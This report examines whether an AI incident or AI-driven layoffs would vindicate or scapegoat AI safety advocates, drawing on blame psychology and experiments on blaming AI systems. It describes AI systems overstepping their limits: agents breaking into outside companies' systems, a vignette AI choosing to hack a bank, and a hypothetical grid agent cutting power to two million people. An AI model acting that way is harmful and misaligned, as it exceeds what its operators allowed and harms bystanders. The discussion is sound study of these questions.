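# Would an AI Disaster or Mass Layoffs Vindicate AI Safety Advocates or Turn Blame on Them?

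## What would count as vindication, and what as scapegoating?

AI safety advocates publicly warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could do severe harm, and they urge precautions against it. The harms they warn about include cyberattacks on infrastructure, the loss of human control over AI systems and, at the extreme, human extinction. Advocates have argued among themselves for years about how a visible AI failure or a wave of layoffs would affect their standing. The argument became practical in 2026, when AI agents broke into outside companies' computer systems and the US president later called warnings about AI a hoax.

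Three other groups are also involved. Developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the models. Evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Governments decide whether to set rules for developers and evaluators.

The advocates are a mixed group. Some campaign against the developers from outside. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Others work for the developers. *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, by Ishual and Bagiński, describes people who joined an AI laboratory to make the technology safer, but who consider the race between laboratories unacceptably dangerous and would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI,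 roughly AI that matches people at most mental work). Joe Borelli's opinion column in the Washington Examiner, *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), reports that by the end of August 2026, 1,370 employees of prominent AI companies had signed a statement warning that AI might outrun their ability to understand or control it. The advocates also include some company heads. In *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Gardels reports the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that most warnings of possible extinction come from the chief executives of the top AI companies.

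So one incident could prove an employee's warning right and also disgrace the company they work for. Unlike an outside campaigner, an employee also contributes something to what the company builds, and a fair division of blame has to account for that.

### Blame, cause and liability

Causal responsibility is having caused an outcome, which is all people mean when they say a hurricane is to blame for wrecking a harbour. Moral blame, the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014), is a response to a person for something wrong or bad in what they did, thought or are. Philosophers disagree about whether that response is fundamentally a judgement, an emotion such as anger, a change in how one treats the person, or a form of protest. Legal liability is a duty, enforceable in court, to pay compensation or accept a penalty.

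In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion, with no reason to expect one. That person caused the explosion but may not deserve blame for it. If an electrician had wired the switch carelessly while working for a contracting firm, the electrician would deserve the blame. The firm might well have to pay the damages, since many legal systems make employers answer for their staff's negligence at work. If a safety inspector had also complained about the wiring for months, people would mention her when discussing the explosion, even though she didn't cause it and wouldn't owe damages.

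An AI incident has the same structure but involves more people. A model carries out the harmful act, engineers at a developer trained it, a second company may have deployed it, and officials may have had the power to prevent the harm. The advocate is in the same position as the inspector, unless she also works for one of the companies.

### Three degrees of vindication and a test for scapegoating

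Vindication means that others recognise a person as having been right. It comes in degrees, and each leaves different evidence behind:

- Credit: people acknowledge that the warning was correct. Opinion polls, press coverage and admissions by former critics would show it.
- Influence: people with power begin to consult the person who warned, appoint her or pay for her work.
- Adopted policy: the precaution she asked for becomes a rule that binds someone.

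None of these guarantees the next. A government can adopt the inspector's wiring code without mentioning her, adopt it for reasons she never gave, or adopt a bad version of it. One commenter on a 2022 forum post, *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, expected that after a disaster Congress would ban or require things by criteria that made sense to Congress, and might accidentally outlaw some of the more promising approaches to safety. A new law therefore counts as vindication only to the extent that it resembles what the advocates wanted.

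*A dual-motive model of scapegoating* (Rothschild and colleagues, 2012) defines scapegoating as attributing inordinate blame for a bad outcome to a target person or group. It proposes two motives. Blaming someone else relieves people's guilt over their own part in the outcome, and it gives them a sense of control by providing a clear explanation for something that otherwise seems inexplicable. The paper's three studies supported the model.

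This report counts blame as scapegoating only if it is far out of proportion to the target's part in causing the harm and also benefits whoever does the blaming. Benefit alone isn't enough, because blame can be both useful and deserved. On some philosophical accounts, the whole point of blame is its good effects, such as deterring future carelessness, though critics object that these accounts could also justify blaming people known to be innocent. Chislenko argues in *Causal Blame* that blaming people characteristically involves exaggerating their causal role. If he is right, a test based only on exaggeration would count nearly all angry blame as scapegoating.

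By that test, a senator who says the advocates' forecasts were wrong is only criticising them. He is scapegoating them if he says their alarmism caused the harm and so avoids questions about his own oversight. The laboratory employee's case is harder because she played some part in causing the harm, and someone has to estimate how large that part was before calling the blame excessive.

AI safety advocates can be vindicated and scapegoated at the same time, because different audiences judge by different standards. Audiences diverged widely over the suspicion that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan. As The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* recounts, expert institutions and mainstream outlets rejected it in early 2020 as a baseless and even racist conspiracy theory; some years later President Trump was preparing a crackdown on virology. An AI safety advocate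 could likewise have most of the public behind her and the White House against her while a court weighed her old warnings as evidence against a developer. The questions of what the public believes, what politicians say and who ends up in court therefore need separate answers.

### Incidents and job shocks

An incident here means a specific, visible event in which an AI system causes harm or escapes its operators' control. It has a date, a named system and, usually, a company that owns the system. A job shock is a fast, widely noticed loss of jobs or hiring that people attribute to AI. It develops more slowly than an incident, over months, through the separate decisions of many employers, most of whom also have other reasons to cut staff, such as weak sales. A dismissed worker can name the firm that dismissed her, but a graduate whom nobody hires has no particular firm to name. In both cases,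 the AI developer is further removed from the job loss than the employer.

This difference should affect how strongly people react. Another commenter on the 2022 post suggested that people feel more strongly about deaths that are sudden, vivid and could happen to anyone, and contrasted the September 11 attacks with COVID-19. That is a guess about deaths, and it may not apply to wages. People also have a reason to react to layoffs that they lack for a break-in at a distant company, because layoffs affect their own households.

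Knowing whose system failed does not establish why it failed. When a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable source to a wire with worn insulation beside a leaking coolant line. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with AI developers, who respond to unwanted behaviour by retraining the model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. It can also be unclear whose AI was responsible. A third commenter imagined a nuclear warhead going off in a city, with some experts blaming an AI that hacked the controls and others blaming terrorists or human hackers. In this scenario, by the time there is a fairly convincing case against an AI, the disaster is no longer news and no one knows which AI it was.

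An AI disaster and mass layoffs would also confirm different warnings. Mass layoffs would support people who predicted them but do little for those who warned that AI would escape human control. However, a public that dislikes AI because of layoffs may be more willing to listen to that second warning.

### Two rival expectations

Advocates often use the term "warning shot" for an incident, hoped for or dreaded, that is serious enough to show a danger but too small to be a catastrophe. Some people think a warning shot would prove the advocates right and lead to restraints on AI. The best-known image for this view is the Hindenburg disaster, a comparison made by Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford. In February 2026 he told the Guardian that commercial pressure was pushing companies to release AI tools before they understood the flaws (Sample, *AI race 'raises risk of tech Hindenburg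 disaster'*, 2026). After the Hindenburg burned, he said, the airship was "a dead technology from that point on" (Tangermann, *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*). His candidates for an AI equivalent include a lethal software update for self-driving vehicles and an AI-driven breach of airline systems, and he predicts that something of the sort will happen (RNZ, *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning*, 2026).

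The history fits the comparison only in part. The Hindenburg caught fire on 6 May 1937 while landing in New Jersey, burned in under a minute and killed 36 people; 62 of the 97 aboard survived. Newsreel crews filmed it. American and German companies then cancelled their plans for more airships, according to the historian Dan Grossman in Live Science's *Hindenburg Crash*. But BBVA OpenMind's *The Airship* (2017) notes that four other airship accidents had killed more people, including the loss of the US Navy's Akron in 1933, which killed 73. None of them is as famous as the Hindenburg, so the footage seems to have mattered more than the death toll.

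Airships were also already losing to aeroplanes. Pan American's flying boats had been crossing the Pacific since November 1935, faster and more cheaply than any airship could, and Grossman thinks aeroplanes would have ended passenger airship travel even without the fire. Tom Crouch, a curator at the National Air and Space Museum, says in Smithsonian magazine's *What Really Felled the Hindenburg?* (2017) that the age of the rigid airship had already passed. That probably overstates it, since aeroplanes could not yet take over the Atlantic service, according to the same article. Still, investors and passengers who gave up on airships could turn to aeroplanes. AI has no comparable replacement, so the fire is weak evidence that one disaster could end the AI industry. Wooldridge's prediction is also only about the industry, and AI could lose the public's trust without the people who had warned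 about it gaining any.

Nuclear power is a closer parallel for the advocates themselves, according to lc (2022), writing under a pseudonym in the forum post on curtailing AI research. American activists had said for years that reactors were unsafe, and nuclear scientists had dismissed them as misinformed amateurs. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 did not conclusively kill anyone, but by lc's account the activists then won regulation so heavy that new plants stopped making economic sense. The public reaction, lc argues, depends on whether people have an industry to be angry with. In lc's view, a pandemic looks like an act of nature with some dull institutional failures, whereas a disaster that the media could blame on a large technology company would bring AI research close to a shutdown.

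Those who disagree expect people to reinterpret the event to suit what they already wanted, and to turn against the advocates. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI capable of destroying humanity would not make a clumsy early mistake, so any warning shot would almost certainly come from a weaker system. Developers could explain it away. If a terrorist made a bioweapon with AI help, developers might say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands and that they must hurry to build a better AI for defence.

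Their main precedent, often cited on forums, is COVID-19. Before the pandemic, some biosecurity experts had warned about lax laboratories and about gain-of-function research, which studies viruses by making them more infectious or more deadly. Millions of people then died of a virus that might have come from a laboratory, yet as of August 2025 gain-of-function research continued largely unhindered around the world. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares had argued in 2022 that governments failed to stop this research even though only a handful of researchers wanted it, so they were unlikely to stop AI, which has enormous commercial forces behind it. Replies to the post objected that COVID-19 is a single example, and that slowing the spread of nuclear weapons was probably harder than banning gain-of-function research would be. Others answered that both superpowers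 had wanted to keep the bomb from smaller states and had the leverage to do it.

Part of the COVID-19 argument is now out of date. On 28 July 2026 the US government banned federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research, which Bhattacharya (2026), the director of the National Institutes of Health, announced in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. The ban came more than six years after the outbreak and covers only US federal funding, so it falls well short of a worldwide ban. Two weeks later, Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) raised the possibility that scientific advances had made a laboratory leak more likely despite the political backlash. The government also acted before the pandemic's origin was settled. The Trump administration says a leak from a Chinese laboratory caused it, while The Standard's *US curbs virus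 research Trump blamed for Covid pandemic* (2026) also presents the rival theory that the virus spread from wild animals at a market. It was enough that people in power believed the leak theory. Borelli's Washington Examiner column now cites the episode as a reason to put guardrails on AI, the opposite of how the forums used it.

The COVID-19 precedent is less useful for predicting whether officials would attack the advocates, because blaming them for an incident goes further than explaining it away, which only denies them credit. But officials have already shown contempt for the advocates without an incident to prompt it. Tangermann, writing the month after Wooldridge's interview, quotes Vice President JD Vance dismissing safety concerns as "hand-wringing" and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth attributing them to "left-wing nut jobs".

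The two schools disagree less than they seem to. Both appeal to September 11. lc takes it to show that a government in shock will create large new agencies, and also start a war in the wrong country. Yudkowsky and Soares take the invasion of Iraq to show that officials use a shock to do what they already wanted, but they allow that politicians could use a minor AI disaster to pass a ban in the same way, if enough of them already supported one. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how large a disaster would have to be to bring strong regulation. One commenter on lc's post agreed that a large AI disaster would do so but thought that a small one would not, and that small ones were more likely. Similarly, the head of an AI company, whom Gardels does not name, told Russell that governments would not step in before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. He considered that the best case, because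 the alternative was a larger and perhaps irreversible disaster later.

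## How do people divide blame when an AI system causes harm?

Whether an AI incident vindicates safety advocates depends first on how ordinary people divide the blame, before companies and politicians give their own accounts. Psychologists have long studied how people assign blame for accidents and crimes among humans. In 2026, two research teams ran experiments in which an AI system caused the harm.

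### The path model of blame

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) describes blame as the result of a series of questions. It calls this the path model because each answer determines the next question.

Blame starts when someone notices an event that breaks a norm, such as a theft or a fatal crash. She asks whether a person or group caused it. If nobody did, she may feel angry, sad or worried, but she has no one to blame. If somebody did, she asks whether they did it on purpose.

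On the path model, when people think someone caused harm deliberately, they next consider his reasons. They blame someone who injures an attacker in self-defence much less than someone who injures a person for money. When they think the harm was accidental, they blame someone only if they think he had both a duty to prevent it and the capacity to do so. The duty comes from his role, his relationship to the victim or the context. Drivers, for example, must look out for pedestrians. The capacity includes the physical means to stop the event and the mental ability to foresee it. Developers rarely intend the harm their systems do, so most arguments about AI incidents will be about duty and capacity.

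When Guglielmo and Malle let people ask anything they liked about a bad event, the questions mostly came in the predicted order of cause, then intention, then reasons. The order held even when participants had only two seconds to accept or refuse a piece of information. Monroe and Malle told people that "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most readers take for an accident. Participants revised their judgement more slowly if they next learned Eric's reason for doing it, which implied that he had acted deliberately, than if they learned whether he could have prevented it. People can still skip steps. Someone who hears about a school shooting, for example, knows at once that the shooter caused the harm and intended it.

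There is less evidence on duty. Malle and colleagues note that most studies use stories in which the person clearly had a duty, so few experiments show how people assign blame when the duty is in doubt. It is often in doubt with AI because governments are still deciding what developers must do.

Under the model, someone who blames another person in public also has to give grounds, such as what that person did or knew. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later statement of the same model, adds that communities set standards of evidence for blame because blaming can harm the critic, the person criticised and the community. Anyone who blamed a safety advocate for an AI incident would therefore come under pressure to say what the advocate had done to cause it.

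### When the wish to blame comes first

The path model allows for bias, but in it people mostly reason from the facts to blame. *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (Alicke, 2000) argues that they often reason in the other direction. In this model, people still consider facts about three kinds of control: whether the person acted freely, how much the act contributed to the harm, and whether the person wanted and foresaw the outcome. But they also react immediately to the event and the people involved. If they dislike someone, or the outcome upsets them, they want to blame, and this biases how they interpret the facts. They may then exaggerate the person's control, accept weaker evidence or look for facts that justify the blame, which Alicke calls blame validation.

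In one of his experiments, participants read about a homeowner who shot a man he took for an intruder in an upstairs bedroom. Some read that the dead man was a violent criminal who had burgled other houses nearby, and others that he was the boyfriend of the homeowner's daughter, collecting clothes for a beach trip. Participants then rated how much various details had contributed to the shooting, including the two beers the homeowner had drunk and his bad mood. They rated these details as contributing more when the victim was the boyfriend, although the details were the same in both versions. The causal ratings did not account for the differences in blame, so participants seem to have blamed the homeowner first and then found causes to justify it.

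Dislike of a person's motive has a similar effect. *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992) reports an experiment about a driver who had an accident while speeding home, where other factors also contributed to the accident. Participants named the driver as the main cause more often when he was hurrying to hide a vial of cocaine than when he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for his parents.

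Psychologists disagree about how common this is. Malle and colleagues point out that researchers struggled to replicate early findings that people assign more responsibility for accidents with worse outcomes. Alicke, Rogers and Taylor (2018), in *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?*, still hold that people revise the evidence to fit an initial wish to blame. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to the path model, takes a middle position, in which judgements of blame and cause may keep adjusting each other. The two models make similar predictions about an ordinary accident among strangers, but they differ most when the audience already has strong feelings about someone involved, as many people do about AI companies and their critics.

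### The hacked bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies with roughly 690 people in Britain and the United States, recruited through the online platform Prolific. All five used variants of one story. Henry Brown, an ordinary user, asks a popular AI system to "generate money quickly". The AI decides by itself that the best way is to hack into hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how far it could have foreseen them and how much blame it deserved. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without it. The scores did not have to add up to 100, so participants could blame every party heavily or none at all.

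In Study 1, 50 participants rated the AI higher than Brown on blame (78 against 45), causing the losses (80 against 42) and foreseeing them (68 against 38). When participants explained their answers, they most often mentioned what the parties intended or could foresee (26% of responses), followed by autonomy (20%) and the breaking of norms (18%).

The other studies changed who decided what. In Study 2, about 160 people read one of two versions. In one, Brown told the AI to break into the bank. In the other, he only told it about his political ambitions and his wish to fund a campaign, and the AI formed its own plan to gain influence. Study 3 swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. Study 4 added the developer, and Study 5 split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a software tool that carried it out. Studies 3, 4 and 5 each recruited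 160 people. The mean blame ratings, to the nearest point, were as follows.

| Study and version of the story | AI | User | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI chooses to hack | 78 | 45 | – |
| 2: user orders the hack | 47 | 87 | – |
| 2: AI chooses to hack | 74 | 50 | – |
| 2: AI sets its own goal and hacks | 73 | 49 | – |
| 3: user hacks on the AI's orders | 57 | 87 | – |
| 3: user chooses to hack after a vague request from the AI | 26 | 94 | – |
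| 4: user orders the hack, developer ignored test results | 49 | 88 | 78 |
| 4: AI chooses to hack, developer skipped adequate tests | 68 | 36 | 82 |
| 5: user orders the hack | model 48, tool 50 | 93 | – |
| 5: AI chooses to hack | model 70, tool 79 | 28 | – |

Participants mostly blamed whoever decided to do wrong. When Brown ordered the hack, they blamed him far more than the AI, even though the AI did the hacking. In earlier research where both parties were human, by contrast, people saw the one who carried out the act as more of a cause than the one who gave the order. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI under orders as a tool with little freedom to refuse. Participants also blamed humans more than the AI for the same choice. When Brown decided to rob the bank after a vague request, his blame score was 94, compared with 74 for the AI in the same position.

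More surprisingly, Brown still scored 49 for blame in the version where the AI set its own goal. He had asked for nothing and only talked about his plans, though in the story that conversation set off the AI's behaviour. A slight and innocent causal link was apparently enough for people to blame him substantially.

### What happened when the developer entered the story

The developer took a large share of the blame in both versions of Study 4. In the version where the AI chose to hack, the developer had not run adequate safety tests, which experts in the story said could have predicted the failure. Participants gave the developer 82 for blame, the AI 68 and Brown 36. In Study 2, where the developer did not appear, Brown had scored 50 and the AI 74. Brown's blame fell by about 13 points between the studies, and his rating as a cause fell from 51 to 38, even though in Study 4 he was also at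 fault for leaving the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping.

The fall in Brown's blame was only just statistically significant, and the smaller fall in the AI's blame was not significant. Carro and Lagnado found no significant difference between the two falls when they tested for one directly, so the results do not show that a negligent developer takes blame off the user but not off the AI. A further limitation is that they were comparing people recruited for two different studies. When Brown himself ordered the hack, the developer's presence made no significant difference to his blame.

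In the version where Brown ordered the hack, the developer's own tests had already shown that the AI could find banking systems and suggest ways to attack them. The developer released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. Participants gave this developer 78 for blame, which was not significantly different from the 82 they gave the developer who skipped adequate tests. They rated the developer who had seen the results as better able to foresee the harm, at 81 against 62. The two versions also differed in the user, who was malicious in the first and careless in the second, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, it gives no sign that a developer can escape blame by not looking for dangers.

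These ratings count against the common worry about a "responsibility gap", in which an AI acts so independently that no human seems answerable for it. Participants blamed the AI but still blamed the company behind it. It is uncertain how far this applies to a real incident. All five studies used a story about a bank robbery that opened with investigators having confirmed what happened, whereas people argue for weeks about the facts after a real incident. Participants also saw no party leader or company spokesman telling them whom to blame.

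### Where the AI's share goes in court

A court cannot make an AI system pay damages, because the system is not a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what people do with the system's share of the blame once they learn this. They asked 199 Americans on Prolific to act as mock jurors, each judging two of four stories. In every story, someone had used an AI system and a victim had lost $100,000, but the system had contributed to the loss in only two of the four. The victim sued both the user and the company that had built and deployed the system. In one story, an author emailed his unpublished novel to a friend, who uploaded it to a chatbot for feedback. The company trained the chatbot on the file, strangers got long excerpts out of it, and the author lost his book deal.

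The jurors first learned a simplified legal test, under which an action counted as fault if it showed a lack of care, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and harm of that kind was foreseeable. They then divided 100% of the fault between the victim, the company, the user and the AI system. Of the 190 jurors who passed the attention checks on both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. Jurors blamed the AI much more often in the two stories where it had contributed to the loss. They gave it some fault in 40% of the answers about the leaked novel, but in only 10% of those about a weight-loss plan that a doctor had found safe. Jurors who thought everyday AI systems had more of a mind were hardly more likely to blame the AI.

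Next, Nguyen and colleagues told the jurors that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the 100% again among the other three. Some of the AI's share "leaked" to the user or the victim in 27% or 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, depending on how "leaked" is defined.

The gap comes from two ideas of where the AI's share ought to go. Suppose a juror at first gives the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. One view is that the company should answer for its AI as an employer answers for an employee. It should then take the whole 15% and end up with 55%, so any noticeable rise for the victim or the user counts as leakage, unless an equally large fall for the other cancels it out. By this standard, blame leaked in 71 of 97 answers, or 73%. The other view is that the AI's share should be spread over everyone in proportion to the fault they already had,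 which is how American law usually handles the share of a wrongdoer who cannot pay. The new figures would be about 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user, and only a shift beyond these counts as leakage. That happened in 26 of 95 answers, or 27%. (Two answers dropped out because they had given the AI all the fault, which left no proportions to preserve.)

Three jurors in the study started from this division. One moved the AI's whole share to the company, so there was no leakage. Another gave the victim 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%, which counts as leakage on the first view but not on the second. The third gave the victim 25%, the company 30% and the user 45%, which is leakage on either view because the company had less fault than before the AI was removed from the case.

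The 27% figure is more useful for understanding whom people blame, because a juror who keeps the proportions the same has not changed her mind about anyone. The 73% figure matters more for compensation, because a victim whose share of the blame rises usually recovers less money, whatever the juror was thinking. Both figures count answers in which blame shifted, without measuring the size of the shift.

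The last part of the experiment produced a few small cases of what Alicke describes. Nguyen and colleagues taught some jurors a legal rule with a sharp threshold, such as one under which a victim who bears half the fault or more gets nothing. The jurors then divided the fault again while a calculator showed who would pay what. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in a group that had not learned these rules. But some of the crossings look deliberate. One juror cut the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to keep the compensation, and gave almost the same reasons as before. Another juror, who had learned that a defendant with most of the fault could have to pay all the damages, raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51%. This juror assumed that the company had promised the data would be safe, though the story contains no such promise.

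All the jurors had at least a bachelor's degree, so they were not typical Americans, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey quit before finishing. They also decided alone, while real jurors deliberate together before reaching a verdict.

### A worked example: the blackout

Neither team asked participants to rate a human who had warned of the harm. The path model can still be applied to an invented case, and Nguyen and colleagues give some reason to trust its ranking of the parties. When one party had more of the model's blame factors than another, jurors gave that party at least as much fault in 84% of pairs, compared with the 58% expected if each juror's shares had been assigned to the parties at random. The model was much worse at predicting how much fault each party would get, and parties that matched on all of its factors often got quite different shares.

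Suppose a company that operates a regional power grid buys an AI agent that can open and close substation switches without human approval to prevent overloads. One January evening, the agent calculates that the surest way to keep every line under its limit is to disconnect the lines, and two million people lose power for nine hours. The developer had tested the agent only on small simulated grids, and the regulator had approved it relying on the developer's assurances. Eight months before the blackout, an independent safety advocate had published tests in which the same agent shut down equipment to satisfy a limit. She sent the results to the developer and got no reply.

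Some people would blame the agent. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the AI heavily when it had chosen to hack, but only about a third of the mock jurors assigned any fault to an AI. No human intended a blackout, so under the path model, blame for anyone who helped cause it would depend on whether that person had a duty to prevent it and was able to.

The developer built the agent that cut the power. It had a duty to test the agent properly before selling it, and it could have done that or made the agent ask for approval before large changes. The developer should therefore get heavy blame.

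The grid operator also helped cause the blackout by giving the agent control of live switches. Its job is to keep the power on, and it could have kept a human in charge of the switches. People blamed Henry Brown less when the story included a negligent developer. The operator's blame would probably fall by less than his did, since Brown had no professional duty to anyone.

The regulator failed to act, which can still count as causing harm. How much blame it gets depends on its powers. If it could have refused approval and had staff able to run tests, it had the duty and the capacity to act. If the law only let it check that the paperwork was complete, it had little capacity, and the model predicts little blame.

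For the advocate, the path ends at the question of cause, because the blackout would have happened without her report. She also had no power over the agent, and if she had a duty to speak up, she met it, so her blame should be near zero. The weight-loss story in the jury experiment comes closest to testing this. In it, the chatbot had told anyone with a kidney condition to see a doctor first, and the victim ignored the advice. Few jurors gave the chatbot any fault, and the victim's average share was 64%. But the chatbot had also supplied the diet, and the victim knew about his kidney condition, so the story is only a rough guide to how people would treat a human who gave a warning.

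### What the warning does to the developer, and to the advocate

The advocate's warning affects the developer's share of the blame more than her own. Without it, the developer could argue that nobody could have predicted such odd behaviour, which on the path model means the developer lacked the capacity to foresee the harm. That argument is hard to sustain if her results are dated and there is a record that the developer received them. The results can also strengthen the developer's duty to prevent harm. Malle and colleagues observe that knowing about a risk can create an obligation to take special care, and Nguyen and colleagues told their jurors that a prior warning is one source of a duty to prevent harm.

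Knowledge even affects who people think caused an event. In the three experiments in *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation*, participants rated people with relevant knowledge as more of a cause of the outcome than ignorant people who acted identically, seemingly because participants could more easily imagine a knowledgeable person preventing it.

Carro and Lagnado's results suggest a limit to this effect. Compared with the developer that had not tested properly, the developer that had seen its own test results scored higher on foreseeing the harm but no higher on blame. If people already think a developer ought to have known, proof that it did know may add little blame. A warning should therefore matter most when the danger was not obvious, and it should also matter more if it was specific. Test results for this agent would have helped someone foresee this blackout, but a statement that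 AI might one day do terrible things would not.

The effect is worse for an advocate who works for the developer. Suppose an engineer on the project had written the warning as an internal memo and then kept building the agent. Unlike the outside advocate, she contributed to the blackout, and her memo proves that she saw it coming. The memo also shows that she tried to prevent it, which should count in her favour, and she may have had no authority to stop the release. But the experiments on knowledge suggest that people could judge that she did more to cause the blackout than a colleague who did the same work and suspected nothing.

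The outside advocate's score of near zero is based on the assumption that people start from the facts. If Alicke is right, someone who already dislikes her may blame her first and then look for a causal link. He might claim that her campaign for new rules delayed a software fix, or that her exaggerations had taught engineers to ignore warnings. Brown's 49 points for a mere conversation suggest that even a weak link could lead people to blame her if they believe it. The story stated Brown's link as a fact, but the advocate's accuser would have to persuade people that his claim was true. That might be easier if his listeners already resented her for bringing bad news, or if their own party's leaders were making the same accusation.

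## When do people blame someone who only gave the warning?

Psychologists have found several situations in which people turn against someone who had no part in the harm, so an advocate who only warned of a blackout may be blamed for it even though the facts give no reason to. People may dislike whoever brings bad news. They may also blame a third party because it eases their own guilt, because it makes a frightening event seem easier to control, or because they already believe that a particular group is powerful and hostile. This research looked at attitudes toward nurses, oil companies and ethnic minorities, so it applies to AI safety advocates only by analogy.

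### Bearers of bad news

*Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments on people who deliver bad news they did not cause. In one, which Warren (2019) describes in *"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality*, participants won an extra $2 or nothing, depending on whether a number drawn from a hat was odd or even. One research assistant picked the number and handed it to a colleague, who only read it out. Participants who lost rated this colleague as less likeable than winners did.

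In another experiment, participants imagined a hospital appointment at which one nurse told them whether a skin biopsy had found cancer and another nurse was there to schedule a follow-up. Bad news made participants like the nurse who delivered it less, but it did not make them like the other nurse less. John and colleagues also distinguished this dislike from annoyance at hearing something one disagrees with.

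The researchers think people dislike the bearer of bad news because they want to make sense of bad luck and look for someone who caused it. The dislike was stronger when the news was unexpected or seemed unfair. Participants who imagined a three-hour flight delay rated the employee announcing it especially low if another plane had taken their departure slot.

People also suspected the messenger's motives. Some participants could win 50 cents by guessing whether the next day's main Wall Street Journal headline would have an odd or even number of words. Those who guessed wrong thought the research assistant who told them so had been hoping they would lose. In two further experiments, participants disliked messengers less when they knew the messengers meant well. Messengers who only apologised or expressed empathy still got poor ratings, according to Everyday Psych's *The Bearer of Bad News*.

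Disliking someone is much milder than blaming her. Passengers can dislike an airline employee without thinking she delayed the plane. These experiments mainly measured likeability, though in one of them participants also judged the messenger less competent. Still, if Alicke is right that dislike biases how people interpret the facts, it could lead to blame. Dislike could also reduce an advocate's influence even if nobody blames her, because people are reluctant to take advice from someone they dislike.

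People sometimes punish the messenger. In the experiment in *Shifting Blame?*, a decision maker divided money with a recipient, and either the decision maker or a spokesperson announced the division. The recipient could then punish either of them. When blame could be shifted, recipients punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily for an unfair division if the spokesperson announced it. This seems to be because spokespersons tended to express regret, while decision makers more often pleaded need. A spokesperson speaks for the decision maker, so this result applies better to a developer's safety staff explaining an incident on behalf of their employer than to an outside campaigner.

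Most of these messengers reported something that had already happened, whereas an advocate predicts it, sometimes years ahead. When the disaster happens, a newsreader or company official breaks the news, and the advocate is more like the nurse who schedules the follow-up. People who took the advocate's warning seriously should also be less surprised, which should reduce their dislike. For both reasons, people should dislike someone who predicted a disaster less than someone who announces it.

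The suspicion about motives works against an advocate, however. The research assistant had nothing to gain from a wrong guess about a headline, and people still thought she wanted it. An advocate does gain something when her prediction comes true, such as credit, donations or invitations to advise officials. Some advocates have also publicly discussed whether a limited disaster might help their cause, and a critic could quote those discussions as proof that they hoped for one. An advocate's best defence is probably a record of trying to prevent the harm, such as the test results in the blackout example.

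### Guilt and helplessness

People can dislike someone just for delivering bad news. *A dual-motive model of scapegoating* instead examines why people blame a third party more when they feel guilty or powerless. Its three studies were all about environmental damage.

In the first study, 114 people on a university campus in the American Midwest filled in questionnaires. One group rated how well statements about polluting habits, such as driving when they could walk, described them. Another read that environmental destruction came from unknown sources and rated their control over things like tornadoes and drought. A comparison group answered harmless questions about their personalities. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 6, how much oil companies deserved blame and punishment for environmental damage. The average rating was 3.94 in the comparison group, 4.53 in the group reminded of personal habits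 and 4.66 in the group reminded of unknown causes. Guilt helped explain the higher ratings in the habits group, and a weaker sense of control helped explain them in the unknown-causes group.

The comparison group had read nothing about environmental damage, and that alone might have made it less angry at oil companies. The second study removed this problem by giving all 61 participants, who were psychology students, an article on the dangers of climate change. Different versions of the article blamed young Americans like themselves, middle-aged Americans or unknown causes. The students then wrote a few sentences about either something that made them feel like a good person or something they completely controlled. They then rated how far international corporations deserved blame and punishment, again from 1 to 6.

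| Cause of climate change in the article | Blame after writing about being a good person | Blame after writing about having control |
|---|---|---|
| Young Americans | 2.90 | 4.15 |
| Unknown causes | 4.37 | 2.92 |
| Middle-aged Americans | 3.52 | 3.38 |

Students who read that their own generation was at fault blamed corporations more, unless they had just reminded themselves that they were good people. Students who read that the causes were unknown also blamed corporations more, unless they had just reminded themselves of something they controlled. This is good evidence that guilt and helplessness are separate reasons people blame others. But each of the six groups had only about ten students, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

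The third study examined how blaming another group affects the person who blames. The 64 students read that either young people or unknown causes were responsible for climate change. They then rated how much one other group contributed to it, either oil companies or the Amish, a traditional Christian community that avoids much modern technology. Among students who had read that young people were responsible, those who rated oil companies felt less guilty than those who rated the Amish (3.17 against 4.25 out of 6). They were also less willing to act on climate change (2.74 against 3.57).

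Among students who had read that the causes were unknown, those who rated oil companies felt more in control of their lives (4.81 against 4.11). Unexpectedly, they also felt guiltier (4.17 against 2.95), perhaps because thinking about oil companies reminded them of their own driving.

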